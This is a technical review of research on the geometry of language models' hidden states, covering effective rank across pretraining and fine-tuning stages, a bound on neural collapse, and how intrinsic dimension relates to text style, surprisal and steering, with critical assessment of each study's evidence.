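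## Measurements during training and fine-tuning

Both patterns across depth develop during training, which researchers track using checkpoints, copies of a model saved along the way. An untrained Pythia has no dimension peak across prompts. Skean and colleagues found that prompt entropy in the middle layers of Pythia-410M falls steadily during training, while the earliest layers soon stop changing. In the last layer, the effective rank across prompts falls, rises and falls again during pretraining, although the loss drops almost throughout. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, widens or narrows the cloud of hidden states.

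### Two measures of one cloud

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal et al., NeurIPS 2025) studies checkpoints from two families of models. The Pythia models have 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The two OLMo-2 models have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 trillion tokens. The researchers ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through each checkpoint and kept the last token's hidden state from the last layer.

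Their first measure, RankMe, is the effective rank from variance shares, $\exp(S_1)$. The second, αReQ, describes how quickly the variances shrink from one principal direction to the next. It assumes a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

and reports the exponent $\alpha$ that fits best. A larger exponent means that fewer directions hold most of the variance. In 1,536 dimensions, an exponent of 0.5 gives an effective rank of about 1,200 and an exponent of 1 gives about 235. Both measures come from the same list of variances, so their agreement is a check on the fit of the power law and adds little independent evidence.

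### Three phases of pretraining

In both families, Li and colleagues found the same sequence:

- **Warmup.** While the learning rate ramps up at the start of training, the hidden states collapse onto a few dominant directions.
- **Entropy-seeking.** The cloud then expands, and its effective rank grows two- to threefold.
- **Compression-seeking.** Variance concentrates along the strongest directions again, and the effective rank falls.

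The sequence also appeared in intermediate layers, and it did not depend on the number of texts, their length or the dataset. The effective rank can still change after the sequence, and in OLMo-2 7B it rose and fell again later in training.

The models' text also changes over the same period. After about 5 billion tokens, OLMo-2 7B continued a sentence about a ship at sunset by repeatedly calling the sky "dark". After 3.9 trillion tokens, it wrote a mostly coherent description of the ship, though it still repeated that the captain was a pirate. An undertrained model can repeat itself for many reasons, so these samples do not establish a link between repetition and a narrow cloud of hidden states.

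To find out what the models learn in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia with a simple lookup method called an ∞-gram model. For each token, this method finds the longest preceding stretch of text that also occurs in the training data, and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, about 89 per cent of these stretches were at most five tokens long. The researchers computed the rank correlation between the probabilities that Pythia and the ∞-gram model gave to the answers. A high correlation suggests that Pythia relies on the statistics of short word sequences.

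This correlation rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly, mostly during the compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models first learn short-range statistics and later learn to combine information over longer contexts.

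The evidence for short-range learning is more direct than that for long-range learning. A trivia question is usually only a sentence or two, so "long" here means longer than a few tokens. SciQ offers four options, so a model with partial knowledge can score above chance, whereas TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer. A gradual gain in factual knowledge could therefore look gradual on SciQ and abrupt on TriviaQA.

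### The same phases in a small network

Li and colleagues also reproduced the three phases in a network simple enough to analyse. One matrix maps each input to $d$ features, and another turns the features into a score for each class. The classes correspond to tokens in a language model.

1. The frequent classes separate first, and the main directions of the features align with those of the classifier.
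2. The features spread out as predictions for the frequent classes become more confident, so the effective rank rises.
3. The rare classes separate last. With fewer dimensions than classes, the network reuses its existing directions and encodes most of the new information along the strongest one. The effective rank falls.

The phases appeared only if some classes were more frequent than others and $d$ was smaller than the number of classes. Language models meet both conditions. When the researchers removed either one, the features expanded and then levelled off.

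Their theorem explains part of the fall in effective rank. Under gradient descent, each singular value $\sigma_i$ of the feature matrix changes at a rate proportional to its size, $\dot\sigma_i = g_i\sigma_i$, so strong directions grow faster in absolute terms. But this alone does not lower the effective rank. If singular values of 4 and 1 both double, their variance shares stay at 16/17 and 1/17. For the effective rank to fall, the strong direction must also have a larger $g_i$. This happens in the simulation, since the effective rank falls, but the theorem does not prove that it must. The theory also assumes linear features and inputs that do not interfere with each other, so it offers a possible mechanism for real models but does not show that they use it.

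### Timing and cause

Across checkpoints, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank ranged from $-0.62$ to $-0.89$, depending on the model. These correlations don't by themselves show that compression helps, because accuracy improved while the cloud of hidden states was expanding as well as while it was compressing. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase, and a sample mainly from the expansion would probably give a positive correlation.

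During a training run, the number of tokens seen, the learning rate, the size of the weights and the model's abilities all change together. While effective rank steadily rises or falls, it will correlate with any ability that is improving, whether or not it influences that ability. The Pythia models all trained on the same text in the same order, so a turning point caused by a stretch of unusual text would appear in every size. OLMo-2 trained on different data and is therefore a better replication than another size of Pythia. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

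To test for cause, one would have to change the rank while keeping the data and the number of training steps fixed. They did not do this, but they did delete directions from the hidden states and measure SciQ accuracy again:

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 directions removed | Only top 10 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25, so the ten strongest directions alone are useless for this task, and the models do almost as well without them. The answers to SciQ questions depend on the weaker directions, so the gain in accuracy during compression is unlikely to come from the extra variance that compression adds along the top few.

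### Three kinds of post-training

Li and colleagues next followed Tülu-3.1-8B, which is trained from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to instructions. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of responses and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it generates its own answers, for example to math problems, and receives a reward when they pass an automatic check for correctness.

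The effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. Li and colleagues compare DPO to contrastive learning, which trains image models to separate matching from non-matching pictures and also increases the dimensionality of their representations. The two loss functions have the same form, with DPO's rejected response as the single non-matching example.

The researchers link the expansion in SFT to a closer fit to the training data and poorer performance on other data. As evidence, they took OLMo-2 1B checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations. With more pretraining, the loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations fell, but the loss on another dataset, AlpacaFarm, rose. They also used another language model to compare the outputs of these models with those of copies fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm. The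 Anthropic-HH models' win rate fell from 14 to 9 per cent as pretraining increased.

The checkpoints with more pretraining also had a higher effective rank, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that such models are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. But this experiment varied the length of pretraining and did not control the expansion during SFT, so it cannot show that the expansion itself causes poorer performance on other data.

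The RLVR experiments used competition mathematics problems and measured pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, Tülu scored higher at $k = 16$ than it had after DPO, but lower at $k = 256$. Suppose one model solves half the problems with probability 0.5 per attempt and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem with probability 0.01 per attempt. The first model solves about 50 per cent of the problems with either 16 or 256 attempts, while the second solves about 15 per cent with 16 attempts and 92 per cent with 256. RLVR seems to have made Tülu more like the first model.

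Li and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variety in the answers, which is consistent with the narrower cloud of hidden states. But pass@$k$ depends only on whether answers are correct, not on their wording, so a model could stop solving problems it used to solve only occasionally and still phrase its answers in many ways.

### Successive rounds of fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model several times for different purposes. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether the hidden states narrow from one round to the next. They mostly used LoRA, which restricts each weight update to a few directions, on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. After each round, they ran the same 12,000 prompts and responses through the model and pooled the hidden states of their tokens. To measure how well each checkpoint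 could still learn, they then trained it briefly on a new task and recorded its score.

The table shows measurements of Qwen2.5-1.5B across four rounds of SFT and a short final "refresh" on general instructions. Effective rank is given as a fraction of the model's dimension. Liu and colleagues use "anisotropy" to mean the average cosine similarity between hidden states. Linear CKA compares the arrangement of the hidden states with that in the original model and equals 1 if the two arrangements match.

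| Stage | Effective rank | Cosine similarity | CKA with original | Prediction entropy | Score on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 4.34 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 4.12 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 3.88 | 66.8 |
| Code | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 3.74 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 3.21 | 60.7 |
| Refresh | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 3.67 | 65.2 |

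Over the four rounds, the effective rank fell by 22 per cent and the score on the new task fell by 10.3 points. Mathematics and safety training lowered the rank equally, but safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, had the largest effect on every other measure in the table. Safety training was also the last round, so its position in the sequence could account for part of this effect. In a separate comparison of four models, safety training again scored highest on a combined index of collapse, followed by training on long step-by-step reasoning, mathematics and code. The order was the same in all four models, and scores on new tasks were lowest after safety training and highest after code.

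In these data, a narrower cloud of hidden states is therefore associated with poorer later learning. The researchers give a reason this might be causal. If a new task depends on a direction along which the hidden states have variance $\sigma_v^2$, the number of examples needed to learn it is roughly proportional to $1/\sigma_v^2$, so halving the variance would roughly double that number.

The first five rows of the table are weak evidence for this, since any quantity that changes with each round would predict the score equally well. The refresh is more informative because it raised both the effective rank and the score to slightly above their values after the code stage, even though it was additional training. But it also partly reversed the changes in every other measure, and practice on general instructions may have helped with the new task directly. Liu and colleagues describe a regression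 designed to separate the measures but give no coefficients for it in their text or tables.

Some of the reported values also need an explanation. An effective rank of 0.74 corresponds to more than 1,100 of the model's 1,536 dimensions, which would require the variance to be spread almost evenly. If Qwen2.5-1.5B has a very long first-token vector, as the related Qwen2-7B does, including first tokens in the pool would reduce the effective rank in the affected layers to nearly one dimension. The researchers do not say whether they excluded these tokens. They also report that 24 per cent of the first round's update directions overlapped with those of other rounds, although no round preceded it.

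### Conflicting results on supervised fine-tuning

Li and colleagues found that SFT raises the effective rank, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it lowers the rank in all four rounds, including the general one most similar to Tülu's. Liu and colleagues report higher cosine similarity after preference training, which also suggests narrowing, while Li and colleagues found expansion. Only Li and colleagues tested RLVR.

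The formula for effective rank cannot explain the gap, because both studies use variance shares and differ only in whether they divide by the dimension. The choice of tokens may matter less than it seems. Many of the web texts stop at the 512-token limit, so their last tokens are ordinary words in the middle of a passage. The other differences are larger:

| | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
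|---|---|---|
| Model | Tülu-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Texts | Web pages | Instructions, mathematics, code, refusals and other responses |
| Hidden states | Last token, last layer | Tokens throughout the text, many layers |
| Training | Broad mixture of instructions | One domain per round, mostly with LoRA |

Fine-tuning could make the hidden states for responses to instructions more alike while leaving those for ordinary web text unchanged or spreading them out. It could also narrow the middle layers and widen the last one. Liu and colleagues found the strongest narrowing in the middle and late layers. LoRA could contribute to the narrowing if successive updates keep adding variance along the same directions. The researchers planned to compare LoRA with training all the weights, but report no numbers for the comparison. Measuring both sets of texts at each layer of the same Tülu checkpoints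 would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement and how much from training.

Liu and colleagues treat a high effective rank as a sign that a model can still learn new tasks, but in the OLMo-2 experiment it was associated with greater sensitivity to the choice of fine-tuning data. These can both be true, because a model that learns easily from new examples may also pick up more of their peculiarities.

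### Reasoning and entropy within a prompt

Skean and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 2.5-Math, a version further pretrained on mathematics and fine-tuned on step-by-step reasoning. The math version had higher prompt entropy, and its entropy varied less between examples. They concluded that reasoning fine-tuning helps a model retain more context for later steps.

Their comparison cannot separate the effect of the reasoning examples from that of the extra mathematics, since the two models differ in both. Higher entropy within a prompt also does not necessarily mean that the tokens carry more context, because a shorter first-token vector would raise the entropy even if all other hidden states stayed the same. For the same reason, the result can be consistent with the collapse that Liu and colleagues measured on tokens pooled from many texts after reasoning fine-tuning.

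Two versions of Llama-3-8B adapted for text embeddings show that the training objective affects prompt entropy. Both let every token attend to the whole text, but prompt entropy was higher than in the original model after unsupervised training and lower than in the original after a further supervised stage.

### A lower limit on variation within a class

After long training, image classifiers often show a pattern called neural collapse, in which all images of one class have nearly the same hidden state and the class averages lie at equal distances from each other. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) argues that predicting text prevents this pattern in language models, where each possible next token is treated as a class.

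Suppose a category contains only the tokens "he" and "she", and the model must use the context to choose between them. Its preference depends on $u^\top h$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $u$ is the difference between the two unembedding vectors. If $h$ were the same in every context that calls for a pronoun, the model would always give "he" the same probability. Its preference can change with context only if $h$ varies along $u$.

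Abrahao expresses this as an inequality. Let $q$ be the probability of "he" given that one of the two tokens comes next, $\bar q$ its average over contexts, and $R$ an upper limit on the length of $u$. Let $I$ be the mutual information between context and choice, which measures how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the choice.

1. The information $I$ is at most the variance of $q$ divided by $\bar q(1-\bar q)$, so $q$ must vary if $I$ is above zero.
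2. The function that turns a score into a probability has a slope of at most 1/4. The variance of $q$ is therefore at most 1/16 of the variance of $u^\top h$.
3. The variance of $u^\top h$ is at most $R^2$ times the total variance $V$ of the hidden states in the category.

Together these give

$$V \ge \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I.$$

If $q$ is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, then $\bar q = 0.5$ and $I = 0.37$ nats. With $R = 1$, the variance must be at least 1.47. The scores that produce these probabilities are $\pm 2.20$, so the true minimum variance is 4.83. If $q$ is always 0.5, $I$ is zero and the lower bound on the variance is also zero.

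The proof covers only categories of two tokens, and Abrahao leaves the case of larger categories as a conjecture. The limit also depends on scale, since halving every hidden state and doubling every unembedding vector leaves all predictions the same but reduces the limit to a quarter of its value. Hidden states that all lie on one line along $u$ can satisfy the limit, so it does not require many dimensions. The theorem therefore rules out complete collapse within a two-token category but constrains effective rank very little.

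Measured hidden states vary far more than the theorem requires. Abrahao grouped hidden states from the second-to-last layer of 14 models by the token that came next, and sorted these tokens into ten categories. In 13 of the models, differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79 to 91 per cent of the variance. Differences between tokens in the same category made up 4 to 13 per cent, and differences between categories 4 to 12 per cent. In the other model, GPT-2 XL, differences between categories made up 28 per cent.

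The average hidden states of tokens in a category were more spread out when the choice between those tokens depended more on context. This held for all 16 combinations of model and categorisation, with rank correlations from 0.39 to 0.85. It also held when Abrahao estimated the importance of context from one model and the spread from another, so the correlation is not an artefact of using the same hidden states twice. But the total variance within a category, which is the quantity in the theorem, showed no consistent relationship with the importance of context. Most of that variance presumably serves other aspects of prediction.

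The share of variance between categories also rises and falls during training. In Pythia, it starts at about 0.03, peaks at 0.15 to 0.21 within the first thousand steps, and drops to about 0.06 by steps 4,000 to 32,000. It then grows by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes, but keeps falling overall in Pythia-1B. OLMo-2 1B follows a similar course. Its share falls from 0.20 after 1 billion tokens to 0.08 after 21 billion, then rises to 0.12 after 1.3 trillion. An early concentration on a few coarse categories would fit the initial collapse that Li and colleagues found, but nobody has yet checked whether the two sets of phases line up on the same checkpoints.

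Abrahao excluded Pythia-2.8B because of a loading error. In an earlier version of the work, the software had returned the final model for all eight checkpoints. He noticed the error only because the curve was perfectly flat. He compared the weights of the OLMo-2 checkpoints before using them.

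## Text style and the dimension of hidden states

A language model's hidden states for the tokens of a short story usually have a higher dimension than those for a scientific paper. Most of the evidence on style comes from finished texts. A transformer with a causal mask computes the same hidden states for the same tokens whether it or someone else wrote them. Measuring finished texts therefore shows how style affects hidden states, but researchers have to change the hidden states during writing to find out whether they affect the model's style.

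### Dimension by genre

Pedashenko and colleagues made the largest comparison of genres. They started with 261,758 texts, some written by people and some by language models, from a competition on detecting machine-written text. They removed texts shorter than 150 tokens and those whose estimated dimension was unstable or outside the range 2 to 18, which left 172,750. They ran these through Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which predict the next token, and RoBERTa-base, which fills in missing words. For each text, they estimated the persistent homology dimension of its token vectors at the last layer.

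| Group | Examples of sources | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | arXiv, PubMed | 7.5–8 |
| News and information | CNN, Wikipedia | 8–9 |
| Opinion, forums and fiction | Online debates, short stories | 9–10.5 |

PubMed papers had the lowest average dimension and short stories the highest. The order of the sources was nearly the same in all three models. Reviewers' discussions of papers, which mix technical language with opinion, fell in the middle group.

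The researchers formed the three groups by sorting the sources by dimension, so the groups necessarily differ in dimension. They found that sources with a similar dimension also tend to be similar in style. The match is imperfect, since the top group also contains how-to guides from WikiHow. In a sample of 40 human-written texts, the standard deviation of the dimension was 0.93, about as large as the gap between neighbouring groups.

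The values also depend on the model that processes the text. Within the Qwen3 family, the median dimension of human-written texts rose with model size, with one exception, from 9.4 in the smallest model to 10.4 in the largest. A difference of one unit between two texts therefore means little unless the same model processed both.

### Vocabulary and repetition

Pedashenko and colleagues compared the dimension with measures of vocabulary and repetition. A text has high lexical variety if it uses many different words relative to its length. The table shows some of the strongest correlations.

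| Property of the text | Gemma | Qwen | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of all words | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Variety of function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Variety of word pairs | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Content words shared by adjacent sentences | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.60 |
| Share of content words that recur | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.61 |

The variety of all words in a text accounts for about 22 per cent of the variance in dimension in Gemma and 50 per cent in RoBERTa. Syntax matters much less. In human-written texts, the correlation between dimension and the diversity of sentence structures was only −0.10.

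Texts that are easier to compress have a lower dimension. Pedashenko and colleagues compressed each text with the compression program gzip and found that the dimension was roughly 10 to 25 times the ratio of compressed to original size. If gzip halves a text, its dimension should be between about 5 and 12.5. This range includes the average for every genre, so the compression ratio sets only loose bounds on a text's dimension.

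Repetition lowers the estimated dimension, possibly because occurrences of the same word tend to have similar hidden states. Persistent homology dimension depends on how quickly the length of the shortest network connecting the tokens grows as one samples more of them. In ten dimensions, doubling the number of tokens multiplies this length by $2^{0.9} = 1.87$. A repeated word adds only a short segment to the network. If repetition reduces the factor to 1.8, the estimated dimension falls from 10 to 6.6. Pedashenko and colleagues found such short distances between repeated tokens, but they describe the effect on the network's growth as a possibility.

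The paper's experiment with misspelled words shows that repetition cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers shuffled the inner letters of every word, using the same misspelling each time a word appeared, so the pattern of repetition stayed the same. The median dimension rose from 8.7 to 11.2 in Gemma and from 8.1 to 10.3 in Qwen, but hardly changed in RoBERTa. Only the RoBERTa result fits the paper's description of dimension as robust to changes that preserve repetition. In Gemma, the increase of 2.5 is nearly as large as the gap between PubMed papers and short stories. A likely cause is that the model splits misspelled words into several rarer tokens.

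### News articles described as student stories

Pedashenko and colleagues tested the effect of language proficiency with the OneStopEnglish corpus, which contains 189 texts in elementary, intermediate and advanced versions. They describe the texts as student-written stories. Even the elementary versions had a higher average dimension (9.5) than the scientific and informational sources, so the researchers concluded that genre matters more than proficiency.

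But the corpus contains neither fiction nor student writing. Its texts are articles from *The Guardian* that teachers rewrote for adults learning English.

News sources in the main dataset had an average dimension of 8 to 9, but these news articles averaged 9.5 in the elementary version and 12.5 in the advanced one. The advanced articles scored about 2 units higher than the short stories. Rewriting an article for another reading level changed its dimension by up to 3 units, as much as the full range of genre averages. These data therefore do not show that genre is the stronger factor. They fit better with an explanation based on vocabulary, because the elementary versions had less lexical variety and repeated more words.

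### Steering with sparse autoencoders

Word counts cannot measure properties such as an emotional tone, so Pedashenko and colleagues looked for these properties in the hidden states themselves. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For a hidden state $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j d_j.$$

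Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j$ is its activation, the amount of that feature in the hidden state. The function $\sigma$ keeps activations nonnegative. Training makes $\hat{x}$ resemble $x$ while keeping most activations at zero. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable property.

The researchers used existing autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features per layer, to look for features whose activation over a text correlated with the text's dimension. A feature of formal expository prose had the strongest negative correlation, at −0.43, and a feature of personal and conversational writing had one of the strongest positive correlations, at 0.40. Summing activations over tokens, as the paper suggests, also tends to give longer texts higher values. A linear model that combined features and lexical measures made predictions that correlated at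 0.68 with the dimension of new texts. Its two most important predictors were measures of lexical variety.

They then steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its hidden states as it wrote:

$$x' = x + \lambda A_i d_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the feature's highest activation in a separate set of texts and $\lambda$ sets the strength. One unsteered passage explained why a classic car might have fuel problems. A feature linked to scientific writing turned it into a paper examining possible causes, and a storytelling feature introduced an experienced restorer named John. Features that correlated with a low dimension generally made the text more academic, while those that correlated with a high dimension made it more personal or informal.

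These tests show that the features influence the model's writing style. Pedashenko and colleagues also conclude that the features' effects on dimension are causal, but they do not report the dimension of the steered texts. Checking that conclusion would require running the steered texts through an unsteered model and measuring their dimension.

The tests also do not show that dimension controls style. For a given sequence of tokens, adding the same vector to every hidden state shifts the states without changing the distances between them, so the intrinsic dimension at the steered layer stays the same. The shift can change the geometry in later layers, but the style could also change because of the shift itself, regardless of dimension.

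### Rewriting the texts instead

Pedashenko and colleagues made the causal claim in an earlier version of the paper and added a more direct test in the published one. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite 40 human-written texts to match the feature descriptions, then measured the dimension again.

| Texts | Number of features tested | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | – | 8.04 |
| Rewritten to match features linked to low dimension | 7 | 7.64 to 8.80 |
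| Rewritten to match features linked to high dimension | 4 | 8.91 to 9.57 |

All four personal or informal styles raised the dimension, and each increase was statistically significant ($p < 0.001$). Of the seven academic and reporting styles, one lowered the dimension, two raised it and four made no clear difference. The original texts already had an average dimension close to that of scientific papers, which may have left little room for a decrease. The paper lists three more features linked to high dimension but gives no results for them.

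Rewriting by Gemini does not by itself explain the increases, because the academic rewrites averaged 8.1 and the informal ones 9.1. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that changing a text's style can change the dimension of the hidden states in a model processing it. It does not isolate the features, because Gemini worked only from verbal descriptions and could have changed the vocabulary, length and tone at the same time.

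### Temperature and repetitive output

In another experiment, Pedashenko and colleagues measured texts that models wrote at different temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. They generated 10,000 texts with the base version of Qwen3-8B and 10,000 with its instruction-tuned version, at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2, and then ran the texts through Gemma.

The dimension of the base model's texts rose quickly between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 and then levelled off, while that of the instruction-tuned model's texts rose slowly and almost linearly. At low temperatures, the base model often repeated itself. When the researchers asked it for a plot summary at 0.2, it produced a long list of prohibitions and ended by repeating "Do not use auguries" over and over. The instruction-tuned model wrote a coherent summary at the same temperature.

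Temperature takes effect only after the model has computed a token's last hidden state, so it changes later hidden states only through the choice of the next token. A repetitive text can therefore have a low dimension even if nothing in the model's hidden states caused the repetition.

### The dispute over surprisal

Texts that use varied vocabulary may also be harder to predict, so dimension could partly reflect a model's uncertainty. Researchers disagree about whether it does. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper on shuffled prompts, found a strong positive correlation between average surprisal and dimension across 2,244 prompts from the Pile. The correlation held from the early layers onwards in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. In OPT, the rank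 correlation was about 0.7.

Pedashenko and colleagues also found that dimension increased with a text's cross-entropy loss, but this relationship almost disappeared after they controlled for length, except among texts with a very low dimension.

| | Viswanathan and colleagues | Pedashenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | The Pile, 22 types of source | Texts by people and language models |
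| Length | Exactly 1,024 tokens | Varied, at least 150 tokens |
| Control for length | Same length for all texts | Loss divided by number of tokens |
| Layers | All | Last |
| Estimator | GRIDE, TLE and ESS | Persistent homology |
| Relationship with surprisal | Strong and positive | Weak |

Viswanathan and colleagues used prompts that all had the same number of tokens, so length cannot explain the correlation they found. The choice of layer cannot explain the disagreement, because at Llama's output the dimension of the scores for all possible next tokens still had a correlation of 0.6 with average prediction entropy. These scores are a linear function of the last hidden state, and their dimension was almost perfectly correlated with that of the last layer.

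The control for length in the other study is harder to interpret, because Pedashenko and colleagues divided the loss by text length without specifying whether it was the total or the average loss. Suppose text A has 200 tokens with an average surprisal of 3 nats, and text B has 1,000 tokens with an average of 4. Dividing their total losses of 600 and 4,000 nats by length correctly gives the averages. But software often reports the loss as an average already, and dividing that by length gives 0.015 for A and 0.004 for B, which makes B appear easier to predict when it is harder. The weak relationship they report is a real finding if they divided the total, but if they divided the average, their control could have hidden a relationship that exists.

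The estimators could also account for part of the disagreement. If one quantity has correlations $a$ and $b$ with two others, the correlation between those two must lie between

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

Two estimators of dimension can agree fairly well and still relate very differently to surprisal. Suppose TLE estimates have a correlation of 0.67 with persistent homology dimension, about the lowest value that Pedashenko and colleagues report, and a correlation of 0.6 with surprisal. The correlation between persistent homology dimension and surprisal could then be anything from −0.19 to almost 1.

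The mix of texts may matter as well. The Pile contains computer code, legal documents and many other kinds of text, and Viswanathan and colleagues calculated their correlation across all of them together. If code is repetitive and easy to predict, it would have low dimension and low surprisal. Differences between types of text could then produce a correlation even if there were none within each type. The evidence favors a correlation across mixed texts of equal length, but it may not hold within a genre. Applying both groups' estimators to texts of equal length from one genre would test this.

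### Why dimension might reflect uncertainty

Viswanathan and colleagues give a possible reason for the correlation. Imagine that a model considers $D$ next tokens and that every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. The average prediction entropy is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{D} \approx \ln D - 0.42.$$

This gives 1.93 nats with 10 tokens and 4.19 with 100. With more tokens, the probabilities also vary in more directions, so dimension and entropy rise together.

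This example assumes the relationship it is meant to explain, because adding a candidate token automatically increases both dimension and entropy. In a trained model, the hidden states could vary along more directions without making more tokens plausible. The earlier example with a thousand near-synonyms also shows that one cloud can have high or low prediction entropy depending on its position. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general proof for realistic models.

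They also found a negative correlation in Llama between the dimension at a layer and a different kind of uncertainty, the entropy of early predictions made from that layer. They obtained these predictions with the tuned lens, which applies a trained transformation to each layer's hidden state to approximate the model's final prediction. The correlation was positive from the early layers onwards in GPT-2 and from the middle layers in Pythia. In OPT and Llama it became positive only near the output, and in Llama it was about −0.5 around layer 20 of 32.

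The negative correlation with the entropy of the early prediction is compatible with the positive correlation with surprisal, because surprisal depends on the final prediction. But it suggests that Llama's early predictions are uncertain about different texts than its final predictions. If the dimension at layer 20 has a correlation of 0.6 with final surprisal and −0.5 with the entropy of the early prediction, then by the formula above, the correlation between these two measures of uncertainty is at most 0.39. Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain the negative correlation.

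### Literary style in hidden states

Hidden states can carry information about style even if their dimension does not change. In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) cut novels into short excerpts and ran them through the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B. They trained a classifier to identify the book from the hidden state of each excerpt's last token.

A linear classifier distinguished George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with over 90 per cent accuracy, but only in the deeper layers and with long enough excerpts. With 13 books and excerpts of 128 tokens, a small neural network was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing. It confused books by the same author more often. The confusion rate was 45 per cent for Woolf's two novels, compared with 2 per cent for novels by other authors.

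This pattern could reflect style, but authors also return to the same subjects, places and kinds of characters. Excerpts from *Silas Marner* and *Mrs Dalloway* could still be separated with 97 per cent accuracy after the researchers shuffled all the tokens in each one, so the words alone are enough to tell the two novels apart. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) reports that proper nouns and topic-related words contribute more to identifying authors, while common words contribute more to identifying genres.

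Sarfati and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate Flaubert from Hugo in French. It was 79 per cent accurate on the French texts and 82 per cent accurate on their English translations, so it must use something that survives translation. That could be style, but characters' names and the subjects of the novels survive as well. The researchers take further tests with artificial texts as evidence against topic, vocabulary and memorised books as explanations. On pairs that included Zola, accuracy was only 63 to 65 per cent.

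*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) compared texts by three French authors with imitations by language models, and found that text embeddings were only moderately to weakly sensitive to the authors' style. Telling an author from an imitator may be harder than telling two novels apart, because an imitation can share the original's subject and vocabulary.

In the work on novels, about 16 principal directions were enough for the best accuracy in separating Eliot from Woolf. Longer excerpts moved the two novels' clouds apart and improved the classifier, but the intrinsic dimension of each cloud stayed below 20 and did not grow. This is compatible with the genre differences above, because those concern all the tokens of a single text, whereas these clouds contain one hidden state per excerpt.

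### Style in a model's own answers

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, looked for the main ways in which a model's answers to one prompt differ. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate 30 answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 0.9.
2. Run each answer through the model and average the hidden states of its tokens in the second-to-last layer.
3. Find the first two principal directions of these 30 averages.
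4. Push the model's hidden states both ways along each direction while it writes, and have a language model describe the difference between the resulting texts in one word.

For a message celebrating a successful project launch, one direction ran from "Hey Team!" to "Greetings esteemed colleagues", and the second model labelled it "Formality". In this case, changing the hidden states during writing did alter the output's style. When people separately rated such pairs of texts, they judged the label mostly or highly accurate 76 per cent of the time.

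Mallavarapu and Gu tested whether the directions matter to people by asking eight participants which aspects of style they would like to control for each of 20 prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, 73 per cent of the labels matched one of these requests. The two directions covered on average 44 per cent of a participant's requests. The maximum possible was 52 per cent, because most participants listed more than two aspects.

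The matching was lenient because a label matched a request if their embeddings were similar enough, even if the words were different. In one run, 62.5 per cent of the labels matched by this standard, but only 25 per cent matched exactly. Each prompt also had around 30 requests, about four from each of eight participants, so a general label such as "formality" had many chances to match.

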